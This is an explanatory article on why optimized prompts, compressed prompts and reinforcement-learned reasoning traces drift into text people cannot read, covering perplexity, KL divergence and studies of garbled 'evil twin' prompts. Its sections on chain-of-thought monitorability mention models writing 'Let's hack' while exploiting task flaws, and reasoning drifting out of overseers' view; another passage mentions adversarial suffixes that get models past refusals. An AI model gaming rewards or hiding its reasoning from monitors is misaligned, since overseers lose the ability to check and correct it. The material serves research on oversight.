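# Why optimizing language models can make their text unreadable

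## What is being optimized, and what counts as unreadable text?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece. Much of the work on these models is optimization, in which engineers either search for the input that produces the best output or adjust the model until its output scores well on some measure. The resulting text is often hard for people to follow, and sometimes it is gibberish, but it may still work. A string of fragments can steer a model as well as a polite request does, and a model can reach a right answer using notes that people can't understand.

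Some unreadable text is harder to understand than others. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" as a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models. It means that only owners can merge. Their extreme example comes from the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, where an evaluation by the organisation METR found lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" just before code. Researchers call a model's movement away from ordinary human language during training *language drift*. When the words stay familiar but their meanings change, they call it *semantic drift*. Sullivan and Koller found semantic drift in a small model trained on school arithmetic, whose reasoning confuses the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog itself, which the problem never states.

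### Tokens, probability and surprise

Language models work on *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. If the vocabulary has no entry for "lower", the word becomes "low" and "er", and a really odd string falls apart into single letters. Almost nothing that a keyboard can produce therefore lies outside a model's range. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

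$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), compares the sentence "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" with the same words shuffled. A model gives the original sentence a much higher probability.

Raw probability shrinks as a text gets longer, so a fair comparison has to take out the length. *Perplexity* does this. It is one over the probability of the text, with the nth root taken for a text of n tokens:

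$$\text{Perplexity} = P(w_1 \dots w_n)^{-1/n}$$

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language whose only words are red, green and blue. If a model gives each word a probability of one third, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of exactly 3, matching the three equally likely options at every step. If a second model gives red a probability of 80% and the other two words 10% each, the same text has a perplexity of 1.89. A good model gives ordinary prose a low perplexity and gibberish a high one.

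Perplexity is only a rough stand-in for readability, though, because it depends on the model as well as the text. Jurafsky and Martin report that one collection of Wall Street Journal articles had a perplexity of 962 under a model that used only word frequencies, and 109 under a model that also used the two preceding words. A model that has drifted may assign low perplexity to its own strange phrases. Perplexity can also miss semantic drift, because a sentence can keep its familiar wording while taking on a private meaning.

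To compare two whole distributions, such as human writing and a model's writing, researchers mostly use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has it as

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is an average over texts drawn from P, and what it averages is how much more probable each text is under P than under Q, on a logarithmic scale. Swapping P and Q gives a different number. Suppose that only two texts exist, an ordinary sentence and a string of gibberish. People write the sentence 99% of the time, and a model writes each half of the time. With natural logarithms:

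- from people to model: 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64
- from model to people: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

If people write the gibberish only one time in a million, the people-to-model figure barely moves, to 0.69, but the model-to-people figure climbs to 6.2, because the model is producing text that people almost never write. If people again write the ordinary sentence 99% of the time and the model produces it only one time in a million, the people-to-model figure is 13.6 and the model-to-people figure only 4.6. The people-to-model figure is the larger one here because the model has almost stopped writing ordinary text.

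The direction of the KL divergence matters because work on this subject uses both directions. Developers often restrain training with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts from the score an amount that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual penalty measures the divergence from the model in training to the reference. Sullivan and Koller define language drift using the opposite direction, from human language to the model.

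### Imitation and reward

A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly written by people. Two kinds of further training matter here.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model further to predict the next token, using chosen examples such as problems with worked solutions. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the example. Tokens in the working count as much as those in the final answer. *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, notes that minimizing this loss amounts to minimizing a KL divergence from the examples to the model. The model therefore learns to write like its examples, whether they are readable or gibberish.

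*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* trains a model on whether its final answer is correct, without giving it text to imitate. The model receives a problem and writes a *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, followed by an answer. A checker compares the answer with the known solution, or runs tests if the answer is code, and in the simplest scheme returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then makes the successful sequences of tokens more probable. When the check is automatic, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

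The reward depends only on the answer, but the update also changes how likely the model is to produce the reasoning. Reasoning that precedes a correct answer becomes more probable, including any phrases that contributed nothing. A habit of writing such phrases is called a *spandrel*, after the leftover space beside an arch. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning trace in this kind of training to the network's internal activations, because nobody supervises the trace directly and training shapes it only through its part in producing a rewarded answer.

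### Four kinds of optimized text

Reasoning traces are the most discussed case, but strange text has also appeared in prompts and in messages between agents. An *optimized prompt* is an input that an automatic search selects because it produces a desired output. One type is the *adversarial suffix*, a string that an attacker appends to a request to get the model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. Compressed prompts express instructions or documents in fewer tokens. Messages between agents that train together on a shared task can turn into a private code.

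| Case | What the optimizer changes | Who has to understand the text | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompts | The input text | A fixed model | How probable the wanted output becomes |
| Compressed prompts | The input text | A fixed model | How well the model still does its task with fewer tokens |
| Messages between agents | The agents' weights | A partner trained alongside | Success in the shared task |
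| Reasoning traces | The model's weights | The same model, a moment later | Whether the final answer is correct |

The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, point out that a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights. An odd prompt can therefore work only through associations the model already has. With agents and reasoning traces, training can change both the writer and the reader, so a word can acquire a meaning it did not have when training began.

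The table simplifies the research slightly, because some compression methods involve no search. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted a model to condense text into a form that models could read but people could not. Still, in all four cases, the score does not depend on whether a person can follow the text.

### Readable to whom, and for what purpose?

Whether text is readable depends on who is reading it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines *legibility* by whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning without outside help, and grades it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). On this scale, a clear trace in Chinese scores 0 if the question was in English. The grade doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a confused trace that pursues a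 wrong approach can still score 4. For example, "Seven times eight is fifty-four, so the answer is fifty-four" is perfectly legible, even though the arithmetic is wrong.

Text that few people can read may still be legible to another model. For example, the Rot13 cipher moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning "add the costs" into "nqq gur pbfgf". Few people can read that at sight, but a model that has learned the cipher may have no trouble. Emmons and colleagues used Rot13 to make good traces unreadable and check that their automatic grader would mark them down. They also score *coverage*, meaning whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer, and an enciphered trace can get full marks for it. One difficulty with the method is that the grader is itself a language model judging what a person could follow. Models may also differ in what they can read,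 since a code that developed during one training run may mean nothing to a model from a different run.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. The model would have chosen B, but the note leads it to choose C, and it then writes a neat derivation of C that never mentions the professor. The derivation is readable but unfaithful, because it leaves out what determined the answer. Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation in full and compare it with the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard, requiring that the content of a reasoning step be present in the model's activations and help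 cause the output.

*Monitorability* is about what an overseer can detect. The overseer may be a person or another model, and the evidence may include the reasoning, the answer and the actions taken. Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting a flaw in a task have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which is easy to detect. An incorrect analysis can be harder to detect, even when the prose is clear. Li and colleagues describe a model that reported a security hole in a piece of C code. It claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory, so that copying the string would overflow the space. The argument sounds technical but is wrong, because a null character marks the end of a string in C, and the function that measures the string stops at the same null as the functions that copy it. A jury of three language models had the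 code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference solution, and still accepted the analysis. Two human reviewers rejected it.

For most pairs of these properties, a text can have one without the other. A monitor could in principle learn that a certain nonsense word tends to come before cheating, and so catch the cheating without understanding the word. A text can also be unreadable but causally important. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information travels upwards through a stack of layers as the model computes each token. Korbak and colleagues explain that only the written tokens can carry a result from the later layers back to the earlier ones, so the model needs the trace as working memory for a long enough chain of dependent steps. Some traces must therefore hold information the model uses, but that information may not be in English. Korbak and colleagues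 allow that tokens might come to carry meanings that people cannot decode.

### When two texts earn the same score

The basic reason optimization can make text unreadable is that unreadable text can score as well as readable text.

For reasoning traces the mathematics makes this plain. Write x for the problem, z for a trace and y for the correct answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on the problem is the probability of ending at y, added up over every trace that might come before it:

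$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Here π is the model's own distribution. The reward depends on a trace only through its effect on the answer. Suppose the model has just two traces available for a question about the price of twelve eggs at three dollars each: "twelve times three is thirty-six" and "egg dozen trip gloam 36". If it answers correctly 90% of the time after either trace, the expected reward is 0.9 however often it writes each one. If accuracy after the second trace were 91% instead, the model would maximize expected reward by always writing that trace, and if it were 89%, by always writing the English one. The same holds for a searched prompt, with the wanted output in place of the correct answer.

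This shows only that drift is possible. If plain and strange text score equally well, the model has no reason to leave English either. Pretraining gives it a strong habit of using words roughly as people do, which Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior", and reinforcement learning starts from there. They expect more reinforcement learning to put that habit at risk, writing that such training "might no longer incentivise legibility". Whether a model drifts depends on where the optimization starts, how long it runs, what else enters the score, and whether the strange text does the job better than the plain text or only as well.

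## Why does searching for the most effective prompt produce gibberish?

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for prompts that would make two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, classify film reviews as positive or negative. These models fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it, so the prompt was a few words and a blank added after each review. With the handwritten words "this movie was", a positive review should make "fantastic" more likely than "terrible" to fill the blank, and RoBERTa classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly this way. Shin and colleagues then had a program choose the words. The best it found for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which raised the accuracy to 91.4%. For BERT, the program's words raised accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%.

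### How the search chooses tokens

The program needs a number to improve. For a review x and added tokens t, it takes the probability that the model gives to the correct label y, summed over the set of words V that stand for that label:

$$p(y \mid x, t) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x, t)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability over a batch of reviews, so a lower loss means a higher probability for the right labels. Another automatic step picks the label words, and some of these are odd too, such as the fragment "philanthrop", which counted as a sign of a positive review.

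Testing every token in every position would take tens of thousands of runs of the model for each change. Gradients offer a shortcut. Inside the model each token is a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the log-probability of the label varies smoothly with those numbers. Calculus gives the direction g in which to nudge the embedding at one position so that the log-probability rises fastest. Swapping the old token u for a new token w at that position then changes the log-probability by roughly

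$$(e_w - e_u) \cdot g$$

where e stands for a token's embedding. The old token is the same for every candidate, so the program can rank the whole vocabulary by the product of e and g alone. The estimate is reliable only for small nudges, and a swap is a jump. The program therefore runs the model on the ten or hundred most promising candidates, keeps the one that really does best, and starts again with another batch of reviews.

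The search ignores grammar. The program changes one word at a time, but turning one English phrase into another usually takes several changes, and the phrases in between are ungrammatical. To get from "this movie was" to "I found it", for example, it has to go through "I movie was" and "I found was". If "I found was" scores well, the program may keep it instead of making the last change. The number of slots is also fixed in advance, so the program has to fill every slot even if two words would have been enough.

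The swaps can't be the whole cause of the gibberish, because *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) produced gibberish without them. It attached a small trainable layer to a compact language model, had it write prompts from left to right, and rewarded it for how well a second model then did the task. With 16 labelled examples per class, the resulting five-token prompts reached 92.5% on the same sentiment benchmark, against 82.8% for a handwritten prompt. Another prompt, which told a model to change the sentiment of a sentence, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The layer started inside a model that writes English, but the reward depended only on the task, and training moved it away from English.

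### Counting the strings

Gibberish outnumbers prose by an enormous factor. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten positions allow

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$$

different strings. Ordinary prose is much more predictable. At a perplexity of 50, a writer has in effect about 50 plausible choices at each position, which makes

$$50^{10} \approx 10^{17}$$

plausible passages of ten tokens, or one string in 10<sup>30</sup>. If effective prompts were scattered evenly among all strings, a program that picked one at random would practically never pick English.

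Effective prompts aren't scattered evenly among possible strings. A model learns from human writing, in which "this movie was" comes before a verdict, while most random strings have no particular effect. Deng and colleagues tested this on the task of changing a review's sentiment. Five random tokens had a combined score of 34.7, hardly better than the 33.6 for no prompt. Handwritten prompts averaged 53.4, and prompts found by search averaged 61.4. So only a very select part of gibberish works as a prompt.

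If prose and gibberish are effective at different rates, either one could account for most of the effective passages. Suppose that one prose passage in a thousand works for some task, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> effective passages. If one string in 10<sup>30</sup> works outside prose, there are 10<sup>17</sup> effective pieces of gibberish, a thousand for every effective prose passage. If the rate is one in 10<sup>40</sup>, there are only 10<sup>7</sup>, and effective prose outnumbers them by ten million to one. Rates this small are far too small to measure by sampling.

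A search improves a starting prompt step by step, so it doesn't sample evenly from the effective strings. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) studied this process in a smaller space, where the search could only delete tokens from a readable prompt. When they repeated a greedy search with the deletions in different random orders, it ended at different prompts with quite different accuracies. Good prompts were also rare. Random sampling seldom found one that beat a simple greedy search, and compared with an evolutionary search, its success rate fell towards zero as the starting prompts grew longer.

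If full prompt search also has many separate peaks, the counting argument matters mostly for the starting point. Ten arbitrary tokens are almost certainly gibberish, and the nearest peak probably is too.

### Garbled twins of ordinary prompts

A searched prompt can also imitate a readable one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an ordinary prompt, had a model write 100 responses to it, and searched for another prompt that would make those same responses as probable as possible. Call the original prompt p\*, the new one p and the responses d. The search is then minimizing an estimate of the KL divergence between the responses to the two prompts:

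$$D_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p) \right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on p, so making the divergence small is the same as making the second term large. A divergence of zero would mean the two prompts have exactly the same effect.

To get a readable prompt for comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the 100 responses and asked it to guess the prompt. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a closer match, with a divergence of 4.4, in a garbled string containing "cation of stars efect". Over 100 prompts for Vicuna-7B, a search that started from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4, beating its guess 54% of the time. A search that started from GPT-4's guess beat that guess 92% of the time, improving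 the match by breaking up a fluent English sentence.

The original prompt was in English, and its divergence from itself is zero, so the best possible answer was a readable sentence. The search practically never found it, but that doesn't show that gibberish works better than English. At least in this experiment, the text is garbled because the search stops at a good string before it reaches the best one. Melamed and colleagues point to the fact that the method edits one token at a time, and they suggest trying searches that insert and delete several.

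The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's garbled prompts to 14 models, including Vicuna, and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 3. On Google's Gemini Pro, 75 prompts earned the top grade, compared with 71 on Vicuna. Claude 3 Haiku did worst, with 36, and on every other model more than half earned the top grade. This is partly because the searches had started from GPT-4's English guesses, and many of the results still contain useful English. One includes the words "data model for a driver on a", which any model could use.

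Deng and colleagues had also found that prompts transfer between models, but the two studies disagree about how model size affects transfer. In Deng's classification tests, prompts found on small models worked as well or better on large ones, while prompts found on large models often failed on small ones. Melamed and colleagues found the reverse in a family of models that differ only in size. The results may differ because Deng's study measured accuracy, which requires getting only one label word right, while Melamed's measured the closeness of the whole response.

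### Adding fluency to the score

To include readability in the score, Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty for prompts that are improbable as text, similar to the KL penalty used when training models. The resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the original less well. The search without the penalty did better on 70% of prompts, though the penalized prompts still beat GPT-4's guesses on 81%. Melamed and colleagues also removed about 15,000 tokens that do not occur in English from the vocabulary of 32,000. This eliminated many odd characters but did not significantly change how well the prompts matched the original.

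Deng and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they required prompts to be readable. Their unconstrained prompts for changing a review's sentiment had an average perplexity of about 254,000, worse than treating every token in the vocabulary as equally likely. Restricting the search to fluent text lowered perplexity to 82 and produced prompts such as "I love my life (", but the score for preserving the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Handwritten prompts, which are also readable, scored 64.2 on the same measure, so at least part of the drop came from the search rather than from readability itself.

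Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, give the most complete account of what is missing. They searched for questions that would lead a small model to a given answer, such as "Roger Federer". The usual search maximizes the probability of the answer a given the question q. They argue that this problem is *ill-posed*, meaning that the score does not pin down a sensible solution, because it ignores how likely anyone is to ask the question. Bayes' rule includes both:

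$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\, P(q)$$

The second factor, the *prior*, cancels the advantage gibberish gets from outnumbering readable text. By the figures above, a typical ten-token passage of prose has a probability of about 10<sup>-17</sup>, and a random string about 10<sup>-47</sup>. To score higher, the random string would have to make the answer 10<sup>30</sup> times more probable. If a readable question already gives the answer a probability of 10%, no other question can raise it more than tenfold, so the best question under this score is bound to be readable.

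Adding the prior to the score still leaves much of the gibberish in place, because the result also depends on where the search starts. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran the one-token search with the prior included, starting from random tokens, and still got strings such as "how didevite coach game of mous instruments of change". It helped a great deal to start from a fluent draft, which they got by training a second model to work backwards from an answer to a question. Without the prior, the search ended far from ordinary English even when it started from fluent text.

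The paper's own method samples prompts instead of always moving to a higher-scoring one. It starts from the backward model's draft and proposes small edits, mostly replacements but also insertions and deletions, taking new tokens from a language model's predictions. It sometimes accepts an edit that lowers the score, so it can pass through a worse prompt to reach a better one. On 371 questions, the resulting prompts were nearly as fluent as the human-written questions but made the answers slightly less probable. The plain search produced gibberish that made the answers more probable than the human questions did.

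A language model judged the sampled question the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. The comparison favors the sampling method, because the other methods started from random tokens. The samples also include ungrammatical questions such as "was the and fought in ww1 together too?" The method was tested on a model with only about a billion parameters.

Even a fluent prompt may not help a reader understand why it works. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about personas, rituals and tone. They discarded any that mentioned the task, tested the rest and asked the model for variations on those that scored best. The prompts stayed readable without a term rewarding fluency because every candidate came from an unmodified language model. On Qwen3.5-27B, these irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, against 68.0%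 for an optimizer that writes instructions for each task. On three smaller models, they scored slightly below the best conventional method. The conventional prompts scored surprisingly low on the large model, at most 83% on school arithmetic, so the irrelevant ones may have been fixing something simple, such as the format of the answers. Either way, a person could not learn what one of these prompts did to the model by reading it.

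### Does the gibberish mean anything?

Only some of the gibberish affects the model's output, and people can partly tell which parts. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) removed tokens one by one from 208 garbled ten-token prompts that made the model Pythia-6.9B produce particular continuations. In 73% of the prompts, at least one token could be removed without changing the continuation at all. These tokens were probably padding for slots that the search had to fill. The last token could almost never be removed. It also tended to lead naturally into the continuation, forming a pair with the next token that was about as common as neighbouring pairs in ordinary text. AutoPrompt's string fits this pattern, since "totally" is a reasonable word to put before "marvelous".

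The remaining tokens ranged from fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, to keywords with only a few substitutes of similar meaning. Changing a keyword sometimes changed the continuation in a sensible way. In one garbled prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The tokens that looked important to the four researchers had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. The order of the tokens also mattered, since shuffling them almost completely destroyed the prompt's effect.

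In the evil twins study, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word. This damaged the garbled prompts more than the ordinary ones, which suggests that the garbled prompts contain little padding. But Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 different replacements in each position and found that many did no harm, so the marker itself may have caused some of the damage.

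Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in ordinary prompts taken from Wikipedia without changing the model's continuation. What was left often looked like a telegram or a list. Models seem to rely on a few words and the end of the text more than a human reader would, and a search for effective prompts exploits that.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended the comparison to 17 open models and a small one that they trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens. They removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's responses changed. One token usually mattered far more than the others. It was most often punctuation, typically at the end of the prompt, though nouns were also common. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the garbled equivalent included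 the words "Bee", "Bananas" and "dancers". Removing its full stop changed the responses by a score of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for "Bee", the next most important token. The original sentence depended almost as heavily on its full stop.

The garbled prompts did use more words that are rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have had less training on rare tokens, which may make the search more likely to choose them. They haven't tested this directly. This bias would exist regardless of how many gibberish strings there are compared with readable ones.

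A simple classifier could distinguish garbled prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy using only a few of the model's activations. Melamed and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a prompt and its garbled equivalent started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The model evidently doesn't turn the gibberish into the original sentence early on and then process it normally. But in most layers, deleting the activations that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt harmed garbled prompts no more than ordinary ones, so there is no sign that gibberish relies on a special, fragile set of activations. The 17 open models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

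Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the boldest case that garbled text has meaning. Their search started from a sentence with its words shuffled and exclamation marks scattered through it, and looked for a string that several models could translate back into the original. They then used the garbled strings as background for plainly worded questions. Five models that had played no part in the search gave these average accuracies:

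| Background text | Questions about invented facts | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |

The invented facts matter because a model could not have known them already. The gap between the last two rows is the most interesting result, because the search added something that an unordered list of the right words lacks. A lot of information was still lost, especially in arithmetic, where it matters which number belongs to which thing.

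Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. These models did about as well as those trained on readable instructions, with a win rate close to 50%. Part of this performance comes from the answers alone. On a broad set of benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training with either garbled or readable instructions, and 58.2% with the instructions left blank. The gap was much larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with garbled instructions and 63.1% with blank ones.

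The name "unnatural language" overstates how much these strings resemble a language. The search selected for strings that could be translated, so they should be expected to carry meaning. They also contain many words from the original sentence, and those words were the tokens with the most influence on the model. When Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of the search, performance dropped significantly. Their results are good evidence that models can recover a message from very noisy text, but they give much less support to the idea of a hidden vocabulary in which strange tokens stand for ordinary concepts.

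### The same search with a harmful target

Adversarial suffixes come from the same kind of search and look strange for the same reason. Many have very high perplexity, so a filter that measures perplexity can easily detect them. Developers could also use the difference in activations that Melamed and colleagues found to detect them.

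## Why can a model read compressed prompts that people cannot?

Most commercial providers charge for every input token, and longer inputs take longer to process, according to *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026). Many prompts now run to thousands of tokens because developers fill them with worked examples, retrieved documents and instructions for agents. Prompt compression aims to get the same behaviour from the model with fewer tokens.

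The search for garbled twins produced gibberish without any price on length. Compression adds one. In its simplest form, it scores a new prompt p by how far its responses diverge from those of the original p\*, plus a charge λ for each token:

$$\text{loss}(p) = D_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) + \lambda \cdot \text{length}(p)$$

If a compressed prompt is scored only on how closely its responses match those of the original prompt, it cannot score higher than the original. When the score also penalizes each token, a shorter prompt can score higher even if its responses match a little less well. The best-scoring prompt is then unlikely to be ordinary prose, which contains many words the model doesn't need. Most methods set a target length instead of a penalty, which has much the same effect. Developers sometimes penalize long reasoning too, though it is less clear that the strange shorthand in reasoning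 traces saves tokens.

### Why prose can be shortened

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character of English would carry about 4.75 bits. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) cites Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that real English carries only about 1.0 to 1.3 bits per character. Roughly three quarters of a text is therefore redundant, meaning readers could have predicted it.

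*Surprisal* is the corresponding measure for a single token:

$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

A token that a model predicted with probability 0.99 carries about 0.015 bits of information, called its surprisal, and one predicted with probability 0.01 carries about 6.6 bits. A compressor that has to drop one of them should drop the first, because the reader could almost certainly have guessed it. Perplexity is two raised to the power of the average surprisal.

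Take the sentence "The museum will be closed on Monday because of a burst pipe", with invented but plausible probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| **museum** | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| will | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| be | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **closed** | 0.08 | 3.6 |
| on | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| **Monday** | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| **because** | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| of | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| a | 0.25 | 2.0 |
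| **burst** | 0.004 | 8.0 |
| pipe | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Keeping the five words with the highest surprisal gives "museum closed Monday because burst". These are 42% of the words but carry 73% of the bits. Most readers could supply the missing "pipe", but they could not tell whether the museum closed last Monday or will close next Monday, because the rule deleted "will be". Surprisal measures how hard a word is to guess, and a word can be easy to guess but still matter.

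### Deleting the predictable tokens

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, built a compressor on this rule. A small language model estimates the surprisals, since outsiders often can't get them from the large model that will read the prompt. The compressor is designed to keep at least 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question, so most of the cuts fall on the worked examples. It first ranks whole examples by perplexity and keeps the least predictable ones, up to about twice the target length. Then it divides the remaining text into segments of 100 tokens and deletes the most predictable tokens in each. When it scores a segment, it uses the shortened version of the earlier segments as context, because the large model will see only that version. Doing all the deletions in one pass lowered accuracy on school arithmetic from 79% to 73%.

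The deletions remove parts of words as well as whole words. In one example, "He rearranged five of these boxes into packages of six highlighters each" became "He reanged five of boxes into of six each". GPT-4 rebuilt all nine steps of a worked solution from the compressed text, which was a seventeenth of its original length. When a weaker small model chose the deletions, GPT-4 did worse and turned highlighter pens into lighters. Some of what GPT-4 appears to recover is plausible invention. In a problem about counting fruit, it filled the gaps with an apple, a pear and a peach that were not in the original.

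In the headline result, GPT-3.5 solved 78.9% of the arithmetic problems with a full prompt of 2,366 tokens and 77.3% with one compressed to 117. But a single ordinary example, at 422 tokens, gave 77.1%, so most of the full prompt was unnecessary to begin with. Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 had trouble reconstructing compressed prompts, even though these prompts helped it solve problems. It may have been using them mainly as a cue to work in steps. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 56.9% at only sevenfold compression. An earlier method, which deleted text by surprisal without the safeguards, scored 44.2% on the arithmetic problems at fifteenfold compression, below the 48.8% the model scored with no examples.

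Compression handles numbers and symbols particularly badly. Jiang and colleagues show a compressed table of radiation strengths in which 0.827E-04 became .827E04, a number a hundred million times larger. The minus sign was easy to predict because every entry in the column had one there. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports the same problem in compressed reasoning traces. Forbidding the program to delete mathematical symbols recovered much of the lost performance.

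LLMLingua-2 uses a small model trained to predict which tokens to discard, instead of relying on surprisal. The model learned from prompts that GPT-4 had compressed (*Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens*, 2025). It can use the words on both sides of a token, whereas surprisal depends only on the words before it. LLMLingua-2 gives each word in a new prompt a probability of being worth keeping, then keeps as many of the top-ranked words as the target length allows, in their original order (*LLMLingua-2*, 2024).

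How well compression works depends on the task. Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, used LLMLingua-2 to cut prompts from an average of 10,300 tokens to 3,000. Summaries were about as good as before, even at 5.7-fold compression. Accuracy at finding a particular passage sometimes fell below 50%, because the compressor had destroyed the paragraph numbering. Scores on some classification tasks, in which the model had to infer the categories from examples, dropped by as much as 52%. Question answering sometimes improved for a small model, Mistral 7B, because the full documents had not fit in its context window. With well-optimized software, Kummer and colleagues found no substantial gain in speed, because compressing a prompt took about as long as it saved. *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods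 on 13 datasets in which compression affected hallucination, the making up of false statements by models.

### Letting a model write its own shorthand

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite the text instead of deleting parts of it. They told the models that the reader was another language model, and asked them to mix human languages freely, replace phrases with symbols and emoji, and keep every detail. They call the result BabelTele.

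One of their examples is a Chinese court judgment about a property title that the sellers failed to register on time. A line of the compressed version reads "π get 🏠, paid 🏠+cert fee 28929", meaning that the buyer took over the property and paid for it and the title certificate. Most parts of this strange-looking text are human conventions. American lawyers write π for the plaintiff and Δ for the defendant, and the model used Δ for the sellers. The judgment's final ruling is in ordinary legal Chinese. A large model has learned all these conventions from human writing, but few people know them all. Zhu and colleagues only prompted the models and did not train them, so Sullivan and Koller describe the method as bringing out an existing potential for language drift.

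BabelTele is very improbable as text. For ten long passages, the average perplexity under Llama-3-8B was 9.6 for the originals, 11.3 for ordinary summaries and 176.6 for BabelTele. Average surprisal rose from 3.3 bits per token for the originals to 7.5 for BabelTele. Good compression should have this effect, because it removes whatever was easy to predict. High perplexity alone doesn't show that a text is dense, though. The prompts that Deng and colleagues found by search averaged about 18 bits per token (under a different model) but carried only a simple instruction.

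These figures also suggest that a text with 7.5 bits per token would need about 44% as many tokens as the original to hold all its information. Anything shorter must leave something out, though perhaps only the exact choice of words. In their headline result, Zhu and colleagues went well below that length, compressing text to 27.9% of the original while keeping 99.5% of the accuracy.

### People lose the thread first

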